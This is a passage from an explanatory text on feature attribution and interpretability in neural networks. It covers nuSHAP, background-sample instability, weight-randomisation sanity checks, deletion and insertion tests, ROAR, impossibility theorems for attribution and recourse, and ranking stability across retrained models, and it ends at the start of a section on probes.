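The proposed repair keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function. A group of features is worth 1 if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example, every group containing x1 is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, so x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. For the alarm, the repair gives (1/2, 1/2, 0).

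Checking a guarantee over all possible inputs is too slow for complex models, so the nuSHAP software can check it over a sample instead. Sampling brings back the problem of correlated features. In the alarm's past data, for example, the alarm sounded in every record with light on. If that data is the sample, light alone appears to guarantee the prediction, and all three sensors get 1/3.

The repair's scores always add up to 1 and are never negative, so they no longer show how far a feature moved the output or in which direction. When the output is a continuous number, the user must also choose how much it may change before the prediction counts as different.

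One objection is that the early counterexamples had only a few discrete values, unlike most neural networks. Létoffé and colleagues answer it with a continuous function of two real-valued features that has the same fault. They also quote a defence of SHAP based on its record in scientific research and the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. They reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and call for reassessing the most significant conclusions in studies that relied on SHAP.

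A stronger defence, which also applies to the two switches, is that the calculation is correct but doesn't measure relevance. Here it divides the difference between 1 and the average of 3/4 among the features, and that average includes inputs where x1 = 0 and x2 matters a great deal. Even so, a ranked chart of features encourages users to read the 0 as "x1 didn't matter".

The counterexamples prove that the fault is possible, but not how often it occurs in trained networks. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 datasets, scoring how well the five highest-ranked features agreed from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical rankings). The score averaged 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris data and 0.00 for a neural network on images of digits. The two tools measure different things, but low overlap doesn't show which is right, and any two methods could easily pick different pixels when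 choosing five out of hundreds.

### How much the background sample matters

An analyst who uses the interventional rule still has to choose the background records. In the alarm data, 75% of records have a score of 1. A random sample of 100 might contain 80 such records, which would reduce the values for smoke and heat from 0.125 to 0.10 each. A change of this size can reorder features with similar values.

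For a neural network, Hwang and colleagues counted how often the top feature changed over five runs of KernelSHAP, each with 100 new background records:

| Dataset | Top feature not the same in all five runs | Top feature differs between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 67.7% | 42.9% |

On the last dataset, on serious late payment, a single run is thus a poor guide to the most important feature. Some explanations on German Credit were also less stable than the average. For the loan applicant whose two explanations had no top-three feature in common, the number of existing credits ranked from 2nd to 11th, and no feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs. Some of the variation on German Credit comes from sampling subsets, because 16 features have too many subsets for KernelSHAP to try them all.

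Using more background records makes runs agree more often on the top features, but it requires more computation. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs disagreed about which features were in the top three in 49% of comparisons with 100 records and 19% with 1,600. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training records reduced the disagreement to zero.

Cluster averages make the results of repeated runs more similar, but they change the value function. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features with 100 cluster averages differed from those with the full training data in 89% of cases. With 100 random records, they differed in 6%.

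Conditional values vary between runs too, because estimating them involves random sampling. For the neural network on the diabetes data, the top feature differed between two runs in 5.2% of comparisons using conditional values and 7.1% of those using interventional values.

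## Tests of whether an attribution reflects the model

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the network actually produces its output, and *plausible* to the extent that it matches what a person expects. If a medical model relies on the patient's ID number, an explanation that lists symptoms would look plausible to a doctor but be unfaithful, while a faithful explanation would list the ID number and look absurd. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) warns that confirmation bias makes it easy to mistake plausibility for faithfulness, because people tend to accept an explanation they can understand.

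Nobody knows the correct attribution for a large network, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. Some tests change the network and check whether the attribution changes. Others remove the features that an attribution ranks highly and check whether the network's output score changes.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

A network's weights hold everything it learned in training, so replacing them with random numbers should change any attribution that describes what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this as a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the output layer first, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the input, computing new attributions at each step. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged.

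The three-input alarm has output weights of −1 for h1 and 0 for h2, and its gradient at (0.3, 0.2, 0.7) is (1, 1, 0). Replacing those weights with 0.4 and −0.8 changes the gradient to (−0.4, −0.4, −0.8). Light now has the largest effect, and the signs for smoke and heat have reversed, so the plain gradient passes the test.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether attributions depend on the training labels. They shuffled the labels and trained a new copy of the network until its predictions matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. Such a network can only memorise, and it does no better than guessing on new images, so its attributions should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. If an explanation of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scan relates to the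 diagnosis.

They compared the maps in four ways:

- Rank correlation of the signed attributions, which is 1 if two maps order the pixels identically and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.
- Rank correlation of the absolute values, which ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, variances and shared patterns of small patches.
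- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the directions of edges in each map.

The networks were Inception v3, a classifier of photographs, and several smaller ones for images of digits and clothing.

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changed substantially |
| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changed |
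| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | The map still looked similar, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero |

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, and the two guided methods failed. The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. In its map for a photograph of a bird, the outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, so a viewer could mistake a largely random network for a trained one. The measures that ignore signs or compare visual structure also stayed high, but the signed correlation dropped almost as soon as the top layers were random.

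### Why a picture can survive

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no network or training. The output closely resembled some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. People would expect to find the evidence for "bird" along the bird's outline, so they can easily mistake an edge map for an explanation.

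A very simple network shows how edges can appear in a saliency map without any learning. It applies one random 3-by-3 filter at every position in an image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. Across a uniform area they are either all on or all off, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

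Integrated gradients and gradient times input also preserve the picture because they multiply by the input, so even random gradients produce a noisy copy of the image. Sundararajan and Taly examined this effect in *A Note about* (2018), a reply to the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which Adebayo's group later expanded into *Sanity Checks*. Sundararajan and Taly traced the apparent failure of integrated gradients on digit images to two choices in the analysis.

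Taking absolute values raised the rank correlation between the attributions for the trained and randomised networks. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0. Including the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image, also raised it. With a black baseline, these pixels get an attribution of exactly zero from any network, and shared zeros inflate a rank correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their positions is set to zero in both.

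The correlation levelled off at about 0.4 with absolute values and the black pixels excluded. Two random lists multiplied by the same image have an average correlation of 0.42, so a network that had lost everything it had learned would produce about the same result. The signed numbers from integrated gradients therefore depend on what the network learned, although a heatmap of their absolute values can hide this dependence. Sundararajan and Taly did not claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy.

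Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of multiplying by the input by leaving that step out. On Inception, this cut the SSIM between maps from the original and randomised models to about half. On BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews, integrated gradients changed strongly under randomisation with or without the multiplication. An attribution for text sums many numbers for each token, and the positive and negative ones largely cancel, so little of the input's pattern remains. A method that fails the test on photographs may therefore pass it on text.

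### The task and the network affect the verdict

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the original tasks made some methods look worse than they are. For example, an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even a perfectly faithful method may produce similar maps for a random network and a trained network that relies on the digit.

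One way to test saliency maps is to use tasks in which the correct map should differ from the map for a random network. In one such task, researchers deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained network classified about 77% of the pairs correctly. Its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, while the map for a random network highlighted both photographs. Plain gradients also passed the test.

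Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps compared by eye, the kind of judgement that *Sanity Checks* warns against. But a method that ignored the weights would fail on every task, so a clear difference on even one task shows that guided backpropagation uses the weights. They accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but worry that almost any method may pass a carefully designed test, which would then be of little help in choosing between methods.

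The network's architecture can affect the result of a randomisation test as much as the task does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four methods on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They inspected 15 detections and scored how much the maps changed after randomisation, with higher scores for more change. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5 and guided backpropagation scored 1, both with and without SmoothGrad. Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, so the method's special rule for ReLUs never applies and it reduces to the plain gradient.

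### Noise and layers that keep their training

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation did badly in randomisation tests but well in a different test. They blurred the 30 patches each method ranked highest and measured the average fall in the network's confidence over 1,000 photographs. Confidence fell much further when they blurred the patches chosen by guided backpropagation than when they blurred those chosen by plain gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

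The first of two proposed reasons for the conflict is that the randomisation test gives noisy attributions high scores. SSIM depends on how far two patches vary together, and unrelated noise has no shared variation, so a method that returned random numbers would score almost perfectly on the test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which may explain part of their good results.

The second reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers trained. In the alarm, smoke and heat get equal gradients whatever output weights we choose, because h1 adds their readings with equal weights, so a faithful explanation should still treat them equally. Likewise, if the lower layers of an image network don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them can't make the output depend on it. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer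 unchanged. In ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed correlated with their original values after Binder and colleagues randomised one layer. They conclude that the test can show whether an attribution responds to the weights at all, but can't rank two methods that both respond.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revised the test in two ways. One version averages the attributions over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, to remove the advantage of noisy methods. Gradient methods did worse under this version, and the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank slightly, from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

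The other version avoids comparing maps altogether. It randomises the whole network and measures the change in the attribution's entropy, which is higher when the values spread more evenly over their range:

Score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

The score is the proportional rise in the attribution's entropy when the network is randomised, so a rise from 2 to 2.5 scores 0.25. A higher score is better, because a random network should give a less informative attribution. This version of the test ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order. Every method's attributions changed to some extent under randomisation, so all the methods passed the yes/no test, but none came close to the theoretical maximum score. Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the three versions of the test on a scale where 1 is perfect,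 and none scored above 0.74.

Researchers still use the randomisation test, often more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies the test to LIME and KernelSHAP as well as gradient methods, and leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test only as a complementary diagnostic. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) randomises all the weights of a weather-forecasting network at once and finds that integrated gradients does fairly well, contrary to the method's earlier reputation.

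The result can still depend on the measure used. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which concerns medical images, two measures gave conflicting results for one type of map before and after randomisation. The cosine similarity was 0.963, where 1 means identical proportions, which suggests almost no change. The top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity can be high for any two smooth maps without negative values.

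*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, illustrates how hard it is to interpret a partial failure. The table gives the rank correlation with the original maps, averaged over 40 images of apple leaves.

| Layers randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because much of its map reflects the structure of the image. However, the correlation fell to about 0.3 once the next few blocks were also randomized. The earlier high values may therefore come partly from the lower layers, which were still trained, as Binder and colleagues would predict.

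An explanation of what a network has learned must change when the network's weights are randomized, but passing this test isn't sufficient. Suppose a program used the weights as the seed for a random-number generator and gave each pixel one of the resulting numbers. Its maps would change completely whenever the weights changed, but explain nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing trained and random networks for other interpretability tools too, including probes, but calls removing false findings this way "a low bar".

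### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the model's score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score should fall quickly, so a lower average is better. An insertion test starts with all features removed and adds them back in the same order. The score should then rise quickly, so a higher average is better. For images, researchers usually report the area under the curve of scores, which is equivalent to the average.

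For the alarm at (1, 1, 1), with 0 standing for an absent sensor, three possible rankings give these results:

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Average | Scores during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, heat, light | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| Smoke, light, heat | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| Light, smoke, heat | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

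The first ranking does best on both tests. The second ranks the unused light sensor above heat but still gets the best possible insertion result, because smoke alone is enough to sound the alarm. The deletion test detects that mistake but can't distinguish the second ranking from the third. Both tests depend only on the order of the attributions, so (0.9, 0.1, 0) would score the same as (0.5, 0.4, 0).

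The result of a deletion test, like a Shapley value, depends on what replaces an absent feature. If the score is 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5, setting b to zero lowers the score by 5 and setting a to zero lowers it by 3, so a test that fills in zeros favours a method that ranks b first. If the test instead adds equal amounts of noise to the features, a has three times the effect of b. Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear models, in which the best methods include gradient times input and integrated gradients when the test uses zeros, but are plain gradients and SmoothGrad when it uses uniform noise.

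Experiments on ResNet-50, an image classifier, compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs. The deletion ranking changed greatly depending on whether removed pixels were replaced with noise, a single colour or a local average. Insertion rankings were more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike natural photographs. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of filler, so it favours methods that restore a natural-looking image in few steps.

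Replacing part of an image with filler that removes information effectively also tends to make the image unnatural, and the network may then respond to the damage. Gentler filler leaves some of the information in place. None of the existing fillers that Picard and colleagues tested avoided both problems. For most types of filler, the network confidently assigned a class to an image made only of that filler. They propose generating a filler image that leaves the network's second-to-last layer inactive, which gives a better compromise between the two problems.

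Masking tests are also partly circular, because many attribution methods work by masking features. Huang and Chan point out that when a test zeroes words and measures the change in probability, a method that scores words by zeroing them should in theory do best. Instead, they count how often the predicted class flips, which may weaken this advantage. A masking test therefore measures how well an attribution agrees with one way of removing words, which is useful only if that kind of removal matters to the user.

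Researchers can also optimise attributions for the test directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) develops a method to improve insertion and deletion scores, and evaluates it with two kinds of replacement because the scores are sensitive to that choice. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises maps for the insertion curve and then examines the network's internal activity. It notes that neither test constrains the computation inside the network. A high insertion score shows that the selected pixels are enough to produce the prediction against a particular filler, but the network may process the altered image differently from the original.

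### Retraining after removal

When a classifier's accuracy falls on masked images, the cause could be either lost information or the images' unfamiliar appearance. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to distinguish the two. The test masks the highest-ranked pixels in the training images and trains a new classifier on the result. Because the new classifier has seen such images before, a large fall in its accuracy suggests that the missing pixels carried information about the class.

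*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) used ROAR to test two methods that learn which pixels to mask. Accuracy fell steeply as more pixels were removed, so both methods passed. They also passed the weight-randomisation test.

Retraining changes what the test measures, however, because the new network may not work like the original. Suppose again that light always equals smoke in the alarm's past data. The alarm uses smoke and ignores light, so a faithful attribution ranks smoke highly. If we remove smoke from the data and train a new alarm, it can use light instead and still be right every time. Smoke would then appear unimportant, although the original alarm relied on it. ROAR is therefore better for finding features that hold information the others lack than for checking how an existing network uses its features. It also takes a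 lot of computation, because each method and each proportion of removed pixels requires newly trained networks.

### When methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found differences between methods even on the same trained language model, and inferred that at least some methods introduce their own biases, since a bias in the model would affect them all.

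Two attributions can disagree and both be correct, as the gradient and integrated gradients do for the alarm at (1, 1, 1), because they are answers to different questions. Sarpong and Commey think the question of which of two conflicting attributions is right is usually ill-posed, since the answer depends on the properties the user wants. They also cite a proof that no method can have every property in a small set of reasonable ones.

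A user who chooses the explanation that looks most sensible is selecting for plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model. It is better to decide on the question first, then compare only methods that address it, using the same baseline and output. Any remaining disagreement may come from sampling, which repeated runs would reveal, or from each method's approximations. Methods that agree can still be unfaithful, for example because they share an unsuitable baseline. Developers can also build models whose attributions are misleading about what the models rely on.

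## What an attribution says about changing an input

When a bank's model refuses a loan, the applicant wants to know what to change. The search for a change to the input that would reverse an unfavourable decision is called *recourse*. The definition of a Shapley value does not imply that raising a feature with a positive value will raise the score, or that a feature with a value of zero doesn't matter. People readily make both predictions about the model's behaviour, which is why an attribution looks like a good guide to recourse.

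Models from earlier sections are enough to break both readings:

| Prediction | Shapley value | Natural reading | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trip of 3 km, shorter than average | Distance: −4 | A longer trip lowers the fare | Each extra kilometre adds 2 euros |
| Alarm for smoke or heat, at (1, 1, 1) | Smoke: 1/2 | Without smoke, the score falls by 1/2 | The score stays at 1 |
| Alarm that needs both smoke and heat | Smoke: 1/2 | Without smoke, the score falls by 1/2 | The score falls to 0 |
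| Two switches that must match, both on | Each switch: 0 | Neither switch matters | Flipping either changes the output from 1 to 0 |

In the taxi example, we can recover the correct rate by dividing the attribution, −4 euros, by the trip's difference from the average distance, −2 kilometres, which gives 2 euros per kilometre. This works because the fare formula is linear. Recovering a neural network's behaviour from its attributions would generally take a more complex rule, if one exists.

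### The theorem and its premises

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that for a large group of methods no such rule can be relied on. Their theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the score responds when a feature moves within some neighbourhood of its present value, for example by up to 0.1 in either direction. It has four premises:

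- *Completeness*: the attributions sum to the score minus the baseline score, or minus the average score if the baseline is a set of inputs.
- *Linearity*: if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- *A distant baseline*: at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that interests the user.
- *A rich class of models*: whatever a model does inside the neighbourhood, the class also contains models that do the same there and take very different values elsewhere.

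Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy the first two premises, if SHAP fills in absent features from a fixed baseline or by the interventional rule. The theorem doesn't cover conditional Shapley values. Ordinary baselines, such as a black image or a sample of training records, satisfy the third premise. Neural networks easily satisfy the fourth, since a few extra units can change the function in one region without changing it in another.

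If the score depends on a single feature x, completeness fixes its attribution:

a = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

The slope of f near x doesn't appear in this formula. Take three small networks with one input, a baseline of 0, and a prediction to explain at x = 1:

| Network | Score at 0 | Score at 0.9 | Score at 1 | Score at 1.1 | Attribution at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
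| 1.5 ReLU(x) − 2.5 ReLU(x − 0.8) | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On a graph, all three lines start at 0 and pass through the same point at x = 1. At that point, one line is rising, another is falling after a peak at x = 0.8, and the third has been flat since x = 0.5. Raising x slightly from 1 would therefore raise the score in the first case, lower it in the second and leave it unchanged in the third. The attribution is 1 in all three cases and the score is also the same, so a reader who knows both still can't tell what raising x would do.

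The general proof uses the same construction. It takes any two kinds of local behaviour that the user wants to tell apart, and one model with each. It then changes both models outside the neighbourhood, where part of the baseline lies, until their average scores over the baseline make the two attributions equal. The models still behave differently inside the neighbourhood, but a rule that uses only the attribution must give the same answer for both.

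Suppose the rule answers "rising" with probability p when it receives this attribution. It is then right with probability p about the rising model and 1 − p about the falling one. In statistical terms, its worst-case sensitivity (the rate of correct answers when the score is rising) and worst-case specificity (the rate when it isn't) satisfy

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Guessing "rising" at random with probability p gives the same total without using any attribution. So in the worst case, no test based on these attributions beats guessing. The result also applies to testing whether a feature matters at all, since the flat network in the table has the same attribution as the two sloping ones.

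A baseline inside the neighbourhood would avoid the problem. With a baseline of 0.95 instead of 0, the three attributions become 0.05, −0.05 and 0, which have the right signs. But they now measure the change in output between x = 0.95 and x = 1, and no longer compare the input with one that lacks the feature.

### Small changes

The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient reliably indicates the direction of the effect if the change is small enough. At x = 1, the three networks have gradients of 1, −1 and 0, which distinguish them correctly. For the alarm at (1, 1, 1), smoke has a gradient of zero and a Shapley value of 1/2, and the gradient is the better guide to what happens when the smoke clears and the heat remains.

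How small a change must be for the gradient to give the right direction depends on how quickly the slope changes. If a smooth function has slope g at the input, and the slope changes by at most L per unit, the sign of g correctly gives the direction of the output's change for any input change smaller than 2|g|/L. Users seldom know L, and the changes useful for recourse are often large. The second network in the table has a gradient of 1.5 at x = 0.75. Raising x by 0.05 raises the score, as the positive gradient implies, but raising x by 0.3 lowers it from 1.125 to 0.95.

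A gradient can also be correct but uninformative. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, even with respect to features that decide the prediction. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses gradients of such step functions as an example of an uninformative explanation. The paper requires an informative explanation to restrict how the model could behave more than the prediction alone does. This requirement is stronger than faithfulness, because even a perfectly faithful explanation can add nothing to the prediction.

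### Do trained networks behave this badly?

The theorem proves that misleading models exist, but training might rarely produce them, in which case attributions could still be a good guide in practice. This is the most serious objection to drawing practical conclusions from a worst case, and Bilodeau and colleagues address it with an average-case result and experiments.

For a simple family of polynomial models, the attribution provably has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. For example, suppose the score is ax + bx², and that over the baseline x averages 0 and x² averages 1. At x = 1, the score is a + b and the average score is b, so the attribution is a. The slope there is a + 2b. If a and b are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on 0, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in about 35% of cases. The signs can differ because the attribution compares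 the score at 1 with an average over distant points, and the curve bends in between. Random polynomials are not trained networks, so this result shows only that the failure doesn't require a carefully chosen counterexample.

The experiments used ten retrained networks for each of eight datasets, some tabular and some image. One task was recourse, which means determining whether moving a feature in a given direction would improve the output. The other was detecting *spurious features*, which means determining whether the output depends on a feature the network should ignore. Because the researchers could query each network, they could compare the answer suggested by an attribution with the network's actual behavior.

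SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance on both tasks. Methods that concentrate on the neighbourhood of the input, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did better on images. The objection is therefore partly valid for local methods on tabular data, where results for trained networks were not always as bad as the theorem allows, but it has little support for SHAP and integrated gradients. Eight datasets are too few to establish how often the failure occurs elsewhere.

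Extra knowledge about a model can also make an attribution more useful, since the theorem assumes that the user has no other information about the model. A user who knows that the model is linear can recover its rates, as in the taxi fare example. If a bank has built its model so that a higher income never lowers the score, an applicant knows the direction of the effect from that constraint rather than from the attribution.

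### Asking the model directly

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends defining the task precisely and then running the model on the changed inputs. To learn whether clearing the smoke would silence the alarm, a user can set smoke to 0 and read the score. The score is 1 with smoke off, 1 with heat off and 0 with both off, so either danger alone is enough to keep the alarm on, which a list of one number per sensor cannot express.

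The number of queries stays manageable if the set of changes is limited. Suppose an applicant could change any of ten features, each up or down by one of three amounts. Testing every single-feature change takes 60 queries, and testing every two-feature change takes another 1,620. An exact Shapley calculation for ten features with 100 background records takes 102,400 queries. It is also less relevant to the applicant, who wants to know about changes to their own record, because it replaces features with values from other people's records.

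When there are too many possible changes to try them all, the user can test a random sample, and the chance of finding an effect depends on how common it is. If 5% of the changes in the chosen range would reverse the decision, 100 random queries have a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of missing them all. They would probably miss an effect that appears in one change in a million. For images, where almost any effect involves many pixels together, the user first has to decide which changes are worth testing.

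Unrealistic inputs are still a problem for direct queries to the model. A model may approve an application with a doubled income and unchanged tax payments, although no real applicant could submit one. Direct queries also don't predict what will happen outside the model. If a higher income requires a new job, the applicant's length of employment falls to zero, and a query that changes only the income doesn't include that change.

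### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Advice about what to change may also have to survive an update to the model. An applicant who spends a year raising their income will probably face a retrained version. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a theorem about this situation for features that are *collinear*, meaning strongly correlated with each other. It concerns rankings of features by their importance over a whole dataset, such as their average absolute SHAP values, and sets three requirements:

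- *Faithful*: if a model's attributions make one feature more important than another, the ranking places it higher.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- *Complete*: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP.

No ranking can meet all three requirements if one possible model relies more on feature A than on B and another relies more on B than on A. Caraker and colleagues call this condition the *Rashomon property*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

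In the alarm's past data, light always equals smoke, so training could produce either the alarm we have been using, which reads smoke and heat, or one that reads light and heat. Both are right on every record. Smoke is more important than light in the first alarm, and the reverse is true in the second. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say smoke above light. A stable ranking must use the same order for both alarms, so it is unfaithful to the alarm that reads light. The opposite order would be unfaithful to the alarm that reads smoke. This argument is the whole proof, which Caraker and colleagues also checked in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs.

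Their theorem is independent of the earlier one by Bilodeau and colleagues, which they incorrectly summarise as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist, since SHAP has both properties. The earlier theorem concerns what we can infer about one model from an attribution, while theirs concerns what we can infer about many models at once from a ranking. A ranking can be correct for one model and still change after retraining.

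The proof is short because it relies mostly on the Rashomon property, so its practical relevance depends on how often real training procedures have that property. Caraker and colleagues argue that it is inevitable when two features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure is random and favours neither. Correlation alone isn't enough. On a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between tree models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, did so in only 2%. In data from Lending Club, a loan company, none of three correlated pairs had an unstable order.

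Instability was still common in their survey of 77 public datasets. They trained 20 tree-based models on each and recorded how many ranked each pair of correlated features in the less common order. In 68% of the datasets, this minority exceeded 10% of the models for at least one pair. Neural networks on the breast cancer data were less stable than tree models, with 87% of the 435 feature pairs above the 10% threshold, compared with 37%. Repeated runs of KernelSHAP on one fixed network put only 11% of pairs above it, so sampling error in the explanations can't account for most of the difference. Changing the training and test records between runs inflated some of these figures. When every tree model used the same records, the share of pairs above the threshold fell from 37% to 23%.

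Conditional Shapley values remove the conflict when smoke and light are exact copies, because both features get equal credit in each alarm. If two features are strongly correlated but not identical, their order can still differ between models. Caraker and colleagues extend their theorem to conditional values for features with equal effects and symmetric causal roles.

### What averaging over models achieves

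DASH makes feature importances more stable but gives up completeness. It trains M models with different random seeds, computes a SHAP importance for every feature in each model, and averages them. The average is more stable because the variance of a mean falls in proportion to 1/M. If half the alarms use the smoke sensor and half use the light sensor, the two sensors have equal average importance and should be ranked as tied.

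With a finite number of models, even interchangeable features will rarely have exactly equal averages. A user therefore needs a test for whether the difference is large enough to take seriously:

Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

Suppose the average difference between two features' attributions over 25 models is 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then Z = 0.02 / (0.10 / 5) = 1, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the features should count as tied. Ranking them by their averages without such a test would still put them in an arbitrary order.

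If the features do differ in importance, a larger ensemble can find the right order. To keep the error rate at 5%, Caraker and colleagues estimate that one needs about

M = 2.71 × (standard deviation / average difference)²

models. An average difference as large as the standard deviation requires only 3 models, but one of 0.15 standard deviations requires about 120. The results accordingly vary a great deal. With 25 models, the rate of reversals fell below 1% in one set of simulations but was still 29.8% for the two measures of tumour size. It was zero with 50 models, but the experiment had only 50 in total, so this says little about how a new set of 50 would rank them.

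A simulation of loan decisions shows both the benefit and the drawback of averaging explanations over many models. The data included five correlated forms of income, such as salary and bonuses. For 43.2% of 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which of 25 models produced the explanation. Averaging gave every applicant a stable main reason, sometimes a tie between several forms of income. But a bank normally uses one model, and that model may have rejected a particular applicant mainly because of their bonus even if the average puts salary first. Caraker and colleagues therefore suggest that anyone debugging a deployed model should report that model's own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning that the single model's values are unstable. Even with both sets of values, an applicant deciding what to change still needs the result of running the deployed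 model on the proposed change.

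## Probes: what can be read from a network's internal activations

Attributions and direct queries relate a network's output to its input, while a probe tests the activations in between. If the probe can predict a property of the input from one layer's activations, researchers call the property *decodable* from that layer.

### Training a probe

To build a probe, a researcher runs many inputs through the network with its weights frozen and records the activations at one layer. Each input has a label for the property being studied, such as "noun" or "verb". The researcher trains a classifier to predict the labels from the activations, then measures its accuracy on examples not used in training.

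The simplest common choice is a linear probe:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations. W holds one row of weights for each possible label, b holds one constant for each, and the softmax turns the resulting sums into probabilities. For a yes/no property, this amounts to computing one weighted sum and predicting "yes" when it exceeds a threshold. A nonlinear probe has hidden layers of its own, so it can learn more complicated rules.

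Alain and Bengio trained linear probes at many layers of image classifiers to predict the same classes as the network itself. In ResNet-50, the probe's error fell almost steadily from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% near the output. No layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, but a linear probe measures whether the information is in a convenient form, which can improve from layer to layer even as the total amount shrinks. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as rows of code. The code contains all the information in the picture, but nobody could quickly spot the lion in it.

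Research on language started slightly earlier. Belinkov traces it to two studies from 2015 that used classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight probed a neural translation system to find out what grammar it had learned. Older translation systems had grammar built in, but this one had learned only from examples. Many similar studies followed, on properties ranging from a word's grammatical role to the length of a sentence.

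### The alarm

Suppose that all eight on/off inputs to the three-input network are equally likely. Its hidden layer then has only four patterns of activation:

| h1 | h2 | Inputs that produce this pattern (smoke, heat, light) |
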